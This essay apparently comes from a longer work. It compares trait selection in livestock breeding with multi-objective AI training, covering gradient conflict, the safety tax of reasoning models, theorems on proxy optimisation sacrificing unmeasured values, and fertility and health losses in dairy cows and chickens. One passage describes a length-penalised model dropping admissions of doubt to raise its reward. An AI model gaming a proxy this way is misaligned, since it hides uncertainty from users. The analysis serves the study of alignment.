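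They tested this by pricking developing wings at a place that normally has no eyespot, which makes an extra one form. The colouring of the extra spots differed between the lines bred for gold and the lines bred for black, so selection on two spots had changed how tissue responded in an unselected part of the wing. Another result makes it unlikely that the two hindwing spots simply resisted changing independently. In the lines bred for opposite sizes on the forewing, the same hindwing spots came to differ in relative size by about two standard deviations, even though the experimenters weren't selecting them.

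The developmental explanation is open to some doubt. The estimated genetic correlation for colour has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 0.9. That would leave less than 5% of the variation for separating colours, and the deadlock would be much less surprising. Allen and colleagues also can't exclude the possibility that the population happened to contain rare gene variants for separating sizes but none for separating colours. Still, the pricking experiment supports the developmental explanation without relying on either correlation.

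The restriction on colour isn't permanent over evolutionary time. Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues (2020), in *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, measured 1,249 males from 288 kinds of related butterfly. In most groups, the two main forewing spots closely matched in colour, but in most species of the Madagascan genus *Heteropsis* the rear spot had a much wider yellow ring. They also moved signalling cells from the rear spot to other places on the wings of 473 pupae. The new spots had narrow yellow rings near the front and wide ones beyond a particular vein. The signal was unchanged, but the tissue on either side of that vein had come to respond to it differently.

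*Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* objects to treating the size result as a case where development imposed no constraint, since every change in an eyespot's size happens through development. That seems right, and it makes the comparison more useful. The spots could change size independently because development gives each one its own signal. A breeder who knows only that two traits are correlated doesn't know whether they share a control or have separate ones, which can matter more than the strength of the correlation.

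### Longer legs at the same weight

Breeders often want to improve one trait while keeping another the same. Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues (2014), in *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass*, tried this with mice, whose shinbones are normally longer in heavier animals. They bred two lines for longer shinbones relative to body mass. After 14 generations, the shinbones were 9% to 13% longer than those of control mice, and body mass was no different, although the genetic correlation between the two traits was 0.40 in one line and 0.48 in the other.

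Keeping body mass constant required negative direct pressure on it throughout, because mass would otherwise have risen along with bone length. Under the simple assumptions used for the herd, holding one trait constant limits progress on the other to √(1 − r²) of the fastest rate possible without that constraint, where r is the correlation between them. At the correlations in these mice, that is about 90%, a fairly small reduction. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be 44%.

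The mice's shinbones also lengthened less than the equation Δz = Gb predicted. Its predictions added up to an increase of 13% to 15% over the generations, while the corresponding observed increase was about 10% in both lines. Marchini and colleagues attributed much of the gap to a few generations in which bone length and mass both fell, perhaps because of conditions in the mouse colony. They bred no line for longer bones and greater mass together, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster that easier combination would have been.

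### When gradients agree or conflict

In neural networks, the closest equivalent to a genetic correlation is the angle between two gradients. A *gradient* lists how much a goal would improve for a slight increase in each of the network's parameters. If we picture it as an arrow, it points in the direction that improves the goal fastest, and a longer arrow means faster improvement. For two goals with gradients g₁ and g₂, the angle θ between the arrows satisfies

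cos θ = g₁·g₂ / (|g₁| |g₂|)

where g₁·g₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |g| is an arrow's length. A small step along g₁ changes the second goal by cos θ times what a step of the same size along g₂ would have achieved. At 60° the second goal gets half the benefit for free, at 90° it doesn't change, and at 120° it loses half of what it could have gained. Developers say that two gradients *conflict* when the angle is more than 90°.

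If the arrows are equally long and the algorithm steps along their sum, each goal improves √((1 + cos θ)/2) times as much as it would from a step along its own arrow. This is the breeder's formula with cos θ in place of r, so angles of 60°, 90° and 120° give the first three rows of the table at the start of this section (0.87, 0.71 and 0.50).

Conflict in this sense is weaker than a trade-off. If the angle between the two arrows is less than 180°, a small step in the direction halfway between them improves both goals. A small step that helps one goal must hurt the other only if the arrows point in exactly opposite directions. At 120°, for example, the goals conflict, but the model hasn't reached the Pareto front. The angle also changes as the parameters change, so a measurement early in training is weak evidence about the angle at the end.

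When the two gradients differ in length, a step along their sum can make one goal worse even though another direction would improve both. Suppose g₁ has length 4, g₂ has length 1, and the angle between them is 120°, so g₁·g₂ = −2. A step along the sum changes the second goal in proportion to g₂·(g₁ + g₂) = −2 + 1 = −1, so the second goal gets worse.

A 2020 technique called *gradient surgery* deals with this by removing from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adding the results. In the example, g₁ becomes g₁ + 2g₂, and g₂ becomes g₂ + 0.125g₁. Their sum is 1.125g₁ + 3g₂, and a step along it improves both goals.

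But 1.125g₁ + 3g₂ is itself a weighted sum. With two goals, gradient surgery in effect chooses new weights at every step and gives more weight to the goal with the shorter gradient. If the gradients are equally long, the new weights are equal, so the step has the same direction as the plain sum and is only longer (by half, at 120°). Raising the learning rate would do the same. This is some reason to expect that a plain weighted sum with carefully chosen weights will often do about as well, and that gradient surgery will look better than it is in comparisons where nobody tuned those weights.

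### Options that no weights can reach

Careful tuning has a limit, though. Suppose a developer scores three versions of a model out of ten for helpfulness and safety. Version P gets 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, Q gets 4 for both, and R gets 1 for helpfulness and 9 for safety. Switching from any version to another raises one score and lowers the other, so all three are on the Pareto front.

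Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety. The totals are

- P: 9w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 8w
- Q: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- R: 1w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w

The totals for P and R always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Q's total is always 4, so no choice of w selects it. The developer gets P at w = 0.51 and R at w = 0.49.

On a graph with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, Q lies below the straight line from P to R, so the front bends inward there. The average of P and R scores 5 on both goals and beats Q on each, so it has a higher weighted total than Q under any positive weights. That total is the average of P's and R's totals, so at least one of them must also be higher than Q's. The same reasoning explains why no weights selected cow C. If Q scored 6 on both goals, it would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

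Losing Q doesn't matter if only the average counts, because the developer can use P for half of all requests and R for the other half, and do better than Q on both goals. A breeder can likewise keep a mixed herd. But the users who get P would have a model that scores 1 for safety. If every answer has to be reasonably helpful and reasonably safe, Q is the only acceptable version of the three. The developer could find it by setting a minimum safety score instead, such as 3.

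Fronts that bend outward are easier, but evenly spaced weights still don't produce evenly spaced results. Take a hypothetical herd in which the best possible growth score is 10 minus a tenth of the square of the milk score. Raising the weight on milk from 10% to 20% moves the best milk score from about 0.6 to 1.25. Raising it from 50% to 60% moves the score from 5 to 7.5, and every weight above two-thirds gives the maximum of 10. A breeder who tried nine evenly spaced weights from 10% to 90% would get the same extreme animal three times and could miss much of the range between 5 and 10.

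### The safety tax

Training a language model to reason well conflicts with training it to refuse dangerous requests. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied two stages of training in large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models became less safe as they learned to reason in the first stage, and restoring their safety in the second made them worse at reasoning.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. If a model solved 70% of a set of problems before the training and 64% after (invented figures), the tax would be 6 percentage points. If it solved 70% or more after, there would be no tax.

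*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea of a trade-off between goals back to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when developers trained them to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. It also cites work showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make language models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. For reasoning models, it describes an experiment with two safety datasets, in which better safety came with a greater loss of general ability. The experiment shows that the choice of data affects how much ability is lost, but two datasets are too few to establish a fixed relationship between safety and reasoning.

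The survey's definition includes the claim that safety training will "inevitably" reduce general performance. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because testing a few methods can't establish that a model is on the Pareto front, where improving one goal must worsen another.

The two-stage procedure is also a form of tandem selection. Developers train for reasoning, then for safety, and each stage undoes part of the other. In Young's calculations, tandem selection fell furthest behind index selection when the traits were opposed. Those calculations were about breeding, not neural networks, but it seems plausible that some of the safety tax comes from pursuing the goals one after the other. *SAVeR$^2$* uses something closer to an index. It first teaches the model to think about safety as it reasons, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally trains the model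 on several automatically checkable rewards together. It aims to improve safety without reducing general ability.

Other attempts to lower the tax keep safety training as a separate stage but change how it works. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several. One group found that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, which is direct evidence that the size of the tax depends on the training data. Another method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. How well this works should depend on whether safety and reasoning have separate controls inside the network, like the sizes of the eyespots, or a shared one, like their colours.

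## Why can an outcome left out of the goals fall so far?

Two traits with separate controls can still affect each other if they draw on the same limited supply of energy, time or money. If only one of them counts towards the score, an optimiser can keep raising the score by taking from the other, possibly until nothing is left. A breeder can use correlations to predict which way an untargeted trait will probably move, and a shared supply helps explain why it keeps moving.

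### Ten hours of labour

Suppose the breeder pays for ten hours of labour a day, and software divides them among milking, feeding calves, watching for cows that are ready to mate, and trimming hooves. The numbers here are invented. Her *utility*, a single figure for how well the farm does by her standards, is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each job. Square roots give each job diminishing returns, so the first hour of hoof trimming is worth more than the second. The software's score includes only milking and calf feeding, because she records only milk and growth.

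| Milking | Calves | Mating watch | Hooves | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.24 | 5.66 |
| 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.43 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

At the start, each job gets one hour and six hours go unused. The software gives the spare hours to milking and calf feeding, which raises her utility from 4 to 6. After that, it can raise the proxy only by taking time from the other two jobs, which lowers her utility to 4.47. Her records look better throughout because the proxy keeps rising.

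As more time moves from hoof trimming to milking, each minute moved loses her more utility and gains her less. While hoof trimming still has its full hour, moving a minute loses about twice as much utility as it gains. Once hoof trimming is down to six minutes, moving the next minute loses about seven times as much as it gains. The best plan would be two and a half hours on each job, for a utility of 6.32. Its proxy is only 3.16, so the software would rank it below every plan in the table except the first.

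Adding a third job to the score reduces her loss but doesn't protect the fourth. If hoof trimming counts too, the software ends up giving three hours and twenty minutes to each of the three scored jobs and no time to the fourth, watching for cows that are ready to mate. Her utility is then 5.48.

Square roots can't fall below zero, which limits how much she can lose. If her utility is instead the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours, it can fall without limit. It starts at 0, rises to 2.77 when the spare hours run out, and drops to −1.43 when the two neglected jobs get six minutes each. At that point the proxy, also calculated with logarithms, can gain only 0.04 more, while each further tenfold cut in the neglected jobs' time lowers her utility by about another 4.6.

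### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that an outcome left out of the goals can fall this far in a wide class of cases. Their model describes the state of the world, s, by L attributes that somebody values. Utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is feasible if every attribute i is at or above its lower bound bᵢ and C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous cost function that also strictly increases in every attribute. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, but it includes fewer than L. The optimiser moves through feasible states so that the proxy approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if it has none. The results hold for any algorithm that does this.

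Their first theorem is that if the state settles at some point, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose one of those attributes were still above its lower bound. Lowering it slightly would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and spending those resources on a measured attribute would raise the proxy. The optimiser could therefore still improve the proxy, so the state would not have settled.

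That needn't be bad, since the lost attribute may have been worth giving up. The second theorem identifies when it is bad. Optimisation is *u-costly* if utility ends no higher than u when the proxy converges to its highest value, and keeps dropping to about u or lower when the proxy only keeps returning towards that value. By the theorem, two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every number u. The second is that for every u, every proxy of this kind and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a level B such that optimisation is u-costly if bₖ is below B.

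A set is *compact* here if it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. This means that a big enough change to the world in any direction must either require more resources than are available or make the world worse than u. Diminishing returns guarantee this under three conditions. First, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute must never rise as the attribute grows, and must tend towards zero. Second, utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Third, the cost per unit of slightly increasing any attribute must never fall below some fixed positive number.

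The logarithmic farm meets the compactness condition if we treat the logarithm of each job's hours as the attribute. The lower bound on those hours then determines whether the breeder ends up better or worse off. If she forbids the software to give any job less than 15 minutes, her utility rises slightly, from 0 to 0.34. If the minimum is 12 minutes, it falls to −0.08.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. When the proxy covered revenue and engagement, utility rose, levelled off and then fell. Every other pair of measured attributes also led to a net loss of utility. Utility is linear here, so the diminishing returns come entirely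 from the limit, because each extra point of revenue uses up more of it than the one before. If no attribute can go below zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the proxy is highest when those two score about 7.1 each and the others score zero. That gives a utility of 14.1, whereas a score of 5 on all four would give 20.

### Worse than what?

As Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the second theorem shows only that optimising a proxy would leave people worse off than they are today if a lower bound were low enough. In Neth's example, utility is happiness plus beauty, neither can go below zero, and a state is feasible if 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty is at most 20. An optimiser that pursues only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a large loss for somebody who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight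 gain for somebody who started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility with a lower limit, although a proxy can still do serious harm when utility has one. Utility in the square-root farm has a lower limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but utility still falls from 6 to 4.47.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and today's state is better than every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum. When it holds, the first theorem implies that if an optimiser settles, it will settle on a state worse than today's. On the square-root farm, the best possible plan with no hoof trimming has a utility of 5.48. The breeder starts below that, at 4, so the condition fails, and she ends up better off. Once she reaches a utility of 6, the condition holds, and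 any optimisation that runs to the end will leave her worse off than if she had stopped there.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. It is still useful, because a breeder can often judge whether a farm with no hoof care would be worse than her current one, even if she couldn't write a formula for her utility. But like the theorems, it describes only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there.

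### An animal's energy

In animal science, *resource allocation theory* similarly holds that an animal has limited energy, so whatever it puts into production isn't available for reproducing or for coping with disease and stress. *Unfavourable Side Implications of Animal Breeding in Livestock Species* (Sbardella and Gaya, 2010) explains the poor fertility of high-yielding dairy cows this way. The cows put their energy into milk and draw down their body fat, and cows in poor condition early in lactation take longer to conceive.

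If this is right, the negative genetic correlation between milk and fertility comes at least partly from pleiotropy, and its strength could change. While cows have energy to spare, more milk needn't reduce fertility, and a breeder who estimates G at that stage might find no link between them. Once selection has used up the spare energy, a forecast based on the old G would fail to predict the fall in fertility. Likewise, using the six spare hours on the farm took no time from the neglected jobs, but every later gain in milking or calf feeding did.

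Energy is a looser limit than ten hours of labour because farmers can provide richer feed. Sbardella and Gaya note that feeding and management can help correct the energy shortage. Poor fertility in high-yielding cows doesn't prove the theory, because a pair of linked genes with no connection to energy could produce the same pattern. The evidence would be stronger if fertility fell less when the same kind of cow got more usable energy from her feed.

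### Paying people for what can be measured

Employers face a version of this problem when they can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better, because teachers paid by test scores would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests didn't cover.

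The economists' model gives conditions under which the opponents are right. For example, suppose a homeowner can measure how fast a builder works but not how carefully. The builder will work some hours without a bonus, finds both kinds of effort equally tiring, and on a fixed wage will divide the time however the homeowner likes. A job done with no care is worthless. If the homeowner offers any bonus for speed, the builder puts all the effort into speed, because an hour spent on care earns nothing extra. Suppose the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the hours spent on care and the hours spent on speed. Eight hours split evenly are then worth 4, while ten hours spent entirely on speed to earn a bonus are worth 0. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

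The result is less extreme when the two kinds of effort aren't perfect substitutes. If a school can measure tested teaching exactly and can't measure untested teaching at all, and teachers do some of both, the best bonus per unit of tested teaching is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of tested and untested teaching. C₂₂ is how quickly the effort of untested teaching mounts as a teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how quickly it mounts as she does more tested teaching. Suppose both kinds are worth £10 a unit. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the two compete for her energy and the best bonus is £5. If C₁₂ is zero, it is the full £10. If C₁₂ is negative and half the size of C₂₂, each kind of teaching makes the other easier, and the best bonus is £15.

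If untested teaching is worth £30 a unit and competes with tested teaching as before, the formula gives a bonus of −£5, which penalises good test results. But a teacher can easily get worse results on purpose, so the best practical bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks that compete with it get harder to measure.

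They cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchise owners keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales after royalties, while managers of similar restaurants owned by the chain typically get no bonus tied to sales or profit. A franchise owner who neglected the restaurant's long-term value would bear the loss, but a manager on a large sales bonus would not. The pattern fits the model, though it doesn't show that managers would neglect their restaurants if the chain paid them bonuses.

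Another of their remedies is to give one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another employee the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak ones. The first employee then has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. This fails when the tasks can't be separated, as is often the case with speed and care.

Weak incentives are harder to apply to an algorithm than to a person. A builder on a fixed wage still does some work and follows instructions, but a reinforcement learning algorithm with no reward has nothing to learn from. The nearest equivalent is to stop optimising early. On the farm, that would mean stopping when milking and calf feeding reach four hours each, but the breeder would have to notice that her utility had peaked, and she records only the proxy.

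### Spare resources and shared work

Spare resources only delay the harm unless optimisation stops before using them up. It could stop because the measured attributes can't improve any further. If milking and calf feeding gained nothing from more than four hours each, the software couldn't raise its score by taking the last two hours from the other jobs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this case by assuming that the proxy always rises when a measured attribute does.

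The argument also weakens when work on a measured attribute produces some of an omitted one. Suppose people notice and treat lame cows while milking, so that each hour of milking also provides half an hour's worth of hoof care. The software still assigns five hours each to milking and calf feeding, but hooves now get the equivalent of two and a half hours, and the breeder's utility is 6.05 instead of 4.47. The theorem assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for others, but here the software can't remove the hoof care without cutting milking, which is one of its goals.

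Suppose a developer rewards a language model for correct answers and penalises length. An admission of doubt uses tokens, so the model can get a higher reward by leaving it out. Polite wording that takes no extra tokens isn't affected by the length penalty, so the penalty gives no reason to expect politeness to fall. Politeness could still change if it is correlated with correctness.

### Linear and diminishing returns

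If the breeder's utility were the total number of hours worked, giving five hours to each of two jobs would be as good as two and a half hours to each of four. In one of Neth's linear examples, two attributes can add up to at most 5, and each unit of the measured one adds twice as much utility as a unit of the other. Putting everything into the measured attribute then maximises both the proxy and utility.

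In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) uses an example with linear returns to argue that going to an extreme isn't always a mistake. A robot doesn't know which of two rewards is correct and can't find out. One reward counts the turns it spends on a square to the left, and the other counts the turns it spends on a square to the right. If the left-hand reward is even slightly more probable, the best policy is to go left and stay there. Before learning which reward was more probable, a supporter of the right-hand reward would agree to a rule of staying on the more probable side, because the rule is equally likely to favour either reward and going back and forth wastes turns.

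With diminishing returns, the robot does better by splitting its turns between the two rewards. Suppose it has 100 turns, the left-hand reward has a 60% chance of being correct and the right-hand reward has a 40% chance, and we ignore travelling time. With linear returns, spending every turn on the left earns 60 on average, and an even split earns 50. If the rewards are instead the square roots of the turns, staying on the left earns 6 on average, while 69 turns on the left and 31 on the right earn about 7.2. Armstrong thinks people fear extreme outcomes partly because they know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both, but the rewards in their examples are linear.

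The robot, however, counts both candidate rewards in its decision, while the breeder's software gives hoof trimming no weight. Diminishing returns lead an optimiser to spread its effort among the outcomes in its score, but they also make it more harmful to leave one out. Armstrong accepts that the argument fails when the right reward isn't among the candidates, and calls this probably the most important problem to solve in the area.

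Readers who replied to the post raised two further difficulties. One worried that, with limited resources, increasing one reward would mean reducing another. Armstrong answered that people often gain from trade even when resources are limited, as in most of the economy, and that the real danger comes from directly opposed rewards. The other difficulty is that it is hard to infer how quickly returns diminish, and a wrong estimate could cause a milder form of the same failure. Averaging over several possible rates may not help much, because the candidates whose returns diminish most slowly reach the largest values and dominate the average. Armstrong suggested rescaling the candidates to prevent this, but rescaling doesn't show which rate is correct.

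## What has breeding for production done to farm animals?

Breeders have selected dairy cows, meat chickens and pigs for higher output for more than half a century. That is long enough for small correlated changes to add up and, if resource allocation theory is right, for an animal's spare energy to run out. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviewed over 100 publications on the results and found harm to health or reproduction in all three species. The most striking cases were in chickens, which breeders had selected intensely and almost entirely for body weight.

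Some of this evidence comes from selection experiments, in which researchers breed one line of animals for a trait and leave another line unselected or select it in the opposite direction. Both lines get the same feed and housing, so a consistent difference between them is probably genetic. Such experiments are rare in cattle because cows are expensive and breed slowly.

Most of what we know about cattle comes from farm records, and farms changed in many ways while breeders were selecting for milk. Oltenacu and Broom (2010) report that lameness in British dairy cows rose from under 10% per lactation in 1980 to over 20% by 1990 (*The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare of dairy cows*). Milk yield was rising too, but farmers were also moving cows into cubicle housing, which they name as one of the causes.

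### Dairy cows

The average American cow gave 5,997 kg more milk in 2007 than in 1957, and Oltenacu and Broom attribute 3,390 kg of the increase to genetics. Until the mid-1980s, most of the gain came from better feeding and management. After that, most of it came from genetics, as farmers used artificial insemination to breed from bulls whose daughters had the best milk records.

Fertility fell over much of the same period. In 143 American herds, the time between calvings rose from less than 13 months in 1980 to more than 14.5 in 2000, and the number of inseminations per pregnancy rose from 2 to more than 3.5. In the UK, 56% of first inseminations led to pregnancy in 1975–82, compared with about 40% in 1995–98.

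Estimates of genetic correlation suggest that selection contributed to this. Rauw and colleagues list five estimates, for cows in their first lactation, of the correlation between milk yield and the number of days from calving to the next conception. All five are unfavourable, ranging from 0.37 to 0.68. A standard formula gives the resulting change per generation:

CR = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is the selection intensity, or how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above average. h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the unselected trait. As a made-up example, suppose milk has a heritability of 0.3, days to conception has a heritability of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 60 days, the correlation is 0.5, and i is 1. The time to conception then grows by 1 × 0.55 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 60, or about 3.3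 days per generation. A farmer would hardly notice three days when the standard deviation among her cows is 60, but after ten generations the time to conception would have grown by 33 days.

The selection experiments give a less consistent picture. The table shows four that Rauw and colleagues compare.

| Breed and number of observations | Milk, high-yield line | Milk, control line | Effect on fertility |
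|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein, 20 | 10,814 kg | 6,912 kg | 217 days to conception, against 74 |
| Jersey, 1,056 | 6,594 kg | 5,528 kg | 110 days to conception, against 99 |
| Holstein, 625 | 9,100 kg | 6,883 kg | No significant difference in the trend |
| Holstein, 187 | 5,454 kg in 26 weeks | 4,944 kg in 26 weeks | 1.9 inseminations, against 1.8 (not significant) |

The largest effect comes from an experiment with only ten cows in each line. In the Jersey experiment, the high-yield cows conceived 11 days later than the control cows, but they were also first inseminated 11 days later (after 88 days instead of 77), so the whole delay arose before the first insemination. Their first oestrus (the period when a cow is ready to mate) came at almost the same time as in the control cows, so the delay may partly reflect when people chose to inseminate them.

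Farm records have a similar problem. Rauw and colleagues warn that farmers may inseminate their best milkers later and give them more chances to conceive before culling them, which makes these cows look less fertile in the records than they are. The evidence that selection for milk lowered fertility is still fairly good, because many studies in different countries found the same unfavourable correlation, but the experiments alone would not establish it.

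Studies of data from before 1970 found little or no association between milk yield and fertility, while later studies more often found that higher-yielding cows were less fertile. Resource allocation theory would predict this change if cows had energy to spare in the earlier decades. Experiments found that high-yielding cows were thinner or more short of energy early in lactation, which fits this explanation.

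The experiments also disagree about disease. In one, 20% of cows with high genetic potential for milk had digestive disorders and 49% had skin or skeletal disorders, compared with 11% and 35% of cows with low potential. A 23-year experiment found no significant differences in udder swelling, difficult births or retained placentas.

Oltenacu and Broom cite a review of 14 genetic studies that found correlations with milk yield of 0.15 to 0.68 for mastitis (inflammation of the udder, usually from infection) and 0.24 to 0.48 for lameness. The review also found a positive correlation with ovarian cysts, whereas the estimates Rauw and colleagues collected were slightly negative. Disease records are difficult to work with because they depend on whether a farmer noticed the problem and wrote it down.

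Inbreeding could also have lowered fertility, even without a genetic link between fertility and milk yield. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) point out in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* that artificial insemination let breeders use a few outstanding bulls very heavily. This increased inbreeding and spread the genetic defects those bulls carried, including an inherited immune deficiency and a malformation of the spine. The harm depends on how many bulls breeders use, whatever traits they select for, so giving fertility a weight in the index wouldn't fully prevent it.

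### Widening the dairy index

The Scandinavian countries included health in their breeding goals earlier than most. In Norway, treatments for mastitis rose from 0.15 per cow per year in 1975 to 0.44 in 1994, then fell to 0.23 in 2002. Oltenacu and Broom take the fall as evidence that selecting for resistance worked. Selection probably helped, but better hygiene or a change in when vets prescribed treatment could also have lowered the number of treatments.

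The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has published a national index since 1971. The current version, Net Merit, estimates how much lifetime profit an animal's genes will add. The table shows each trait's share of the index's total weighting, in per cent, for selected years from USDA (2025).

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Length of productive life | Cow pregnancy rate | Conception rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
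| 1971 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 1994 | 74 | 20 | – | – |
| 2003 | 55 | 11 | 7 | – |
| 2010 | 35 | 22 | 11 | – |
| 2021 | 39 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| 2025 | 39 | 12 | 3 | 3 |

The remaining weight goes to traits such as udder health, body size, ease of calving and feed efficiency. Fertility entered the index in August 2003, 32 years after the first version. VanRaden and Seykora (2003), in *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit*, explain that the weight for fertility came mainly from milk volume and productive life. The new index had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one among recently tested bulls, so most kept roughly the same rank.

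The weight on pregnancy rate in USDA's Net Merit index has fallen since 2010, partly because the index now includes related traits. Infertile cows tend to leave the herd early, for example, and USDA counts the value of extra lactations under the productive life trait. The weights also depend on costs. USDA values one more percentage point of pregnancy rate at $6 over a cow's life, mostly because she has fewer days of lower earnings. If a new technique made poor fertility cheaper to manage, the value of better fertility would fall, even if the cows were no more fertile. USDA notes that society may want to improve animal welfare, but that Net Merit gives welfare no monetary value.

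USDA also forecasts how selection on the 2025 index will change each trait. It multiplies the trait's correlation with the index by the trait's standard deviation and by 0.35, the expected yearly gain in the index measured in standard deviations. For pregnancy rate this is −0.021 × 1.37 × 0.35, or about −0.01 percentage points a year. That figure covers only what a parent passes on, so USDA doubles it to get the change in the animals' own genetic merit, about −0.2 points per decade. A one-point drop adds about four days to the time cows take to conceive, so after ten years they would take less than a day longer. Over the same period, their milk yield would rise by about 700 kg per lactation and their conception rate by about 2.2 points.

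The positive weight on pregnancy rate is only just enough to hold it steady, because selecting for other traits in the index lowers it. Farmers who graze their herds and need all their cows to calve in the same season can use a different index, which values a point of pregnancy rate at $17.30. USDA's correlations imply that, at the same rate of selection, pregnancy rate would rise by about 0.4 points per decade, while the gain in milk would fall to about 520 kg. The two indexes also weight other traits differently, so the weight on fertility doesn't account for the whole difference in milk.

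#### Genes or management?

Better farming can raise recorded fertility even if the cows' genes don't improve. Misztal and Lourenco report in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection* that in the 2010s dairy farmers first responded to heat stress by installing better fans and sprinklers. When fertility stayed low and oestrus remained hard to detect, they turned to timed insemination, which uses hormones to bring cows into oestrus on a schedule so that nobody has to watch for it.

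These practices make it hard to say how much of any recovery since 2003 is genetic. They also affect pregnancy rate, the measure that breeders select on, because it depends on how soon after calving a cow conceives, and a farmer who uses timed insemination may wait longer with some cows than with others. USDA accepts that some differences in pregnancy rate may now reflect these decisions, and it has moved part of the value of pregnancy rate to conception rate, which is less affected by when a farmer starts inseminating. The forecast suggests that if farmers select on Net Merit over the coming decade, most of any noticeable rise in pregnancy rate will have to come from management, while a rise of two points or so in conception rate could be genetic.

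Adding fertility to the index also helped preserve heat tolerance, which nobody had targeted. Milk yield and heat tolerance have a genetic correlation of about −0.4, so selecting for yield tends to reduce heat tolerance. According to Misztal and Lourenco, selection for fertility and survival has partly offset that loss.

### Meat chickens

The University of Alberta describes an experiment that largely separates the effects of breeding from those of changes in farming. Zuidhof and his team raised three strains of chicken on the same feed in the same conditions. One strain had not been selectively bred since 1957 and another since 1978, while the third was a commercial meat chicken from 2005. The team started with 180 chicks of each strain.

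| | 1957 | 1978 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 56 days | 905 g | about 1,800 g | 4,202 g |
| Fastest weekly average growth, per day | 23 g | 44 g | 104 g |
| Feed per gram of growth, first 42 days | 2.9 g | 1.9 g | 1.7 g |

The 1957 birds spilled a lot of feed, which makes them look less efficient than they were. The feed also followed recommendations for the modern bird and may have suited it best. Even so, a more than fourfold difference in weight must be mostly genetic. Rauw and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which selection accounted for 85% to 90% of the increase in body weight.

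#### Legs and hearts

The earlier comparison was between a commercial strain from 1991 and birds descended from a 1957 population. By 42 days, 9.7% of the modern birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the older strain. Tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage at the top of the shinbone fails to turn into bone, affected 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the older strain. The two strains came from different founding populations, so some of the gap might have existed before selection began.

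Another experiment suggests that side effects depend heavily on the choice of target. Researchers selected one line of chickens for high body weight at six weeks and another for needing little feed per gram of growth. Both traits help farmers produce cheap meat, but severe dyschondroplasia affected 28% of males in the first line and 3% in the second, and mortality was 7.4% and 2.0%. Other studies, however, found frequent heart failure in birds that combined fast growth with low feed use, apparently because they produced little heat and used little oxygen for their rate of growth.

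Many of the heart problems involve ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Farmers once saw it mainly at high altitude, where air contains less oxygen, but since about 1980 it has also appeared in chickens at sea level. Rauw and colleagues report that fast-growing birds have smaller hearts and lungs for their weight, and that oxygen may become the limiting factor.

In all three Alberta strains, heart weight rose by only about 70% when body weight doubled. The researchers found no clear change in this relationship between 1957 and 2005. The modern bird's heart therefore seems to be a smaller share of its body mainly because the body grows so large at a young age.

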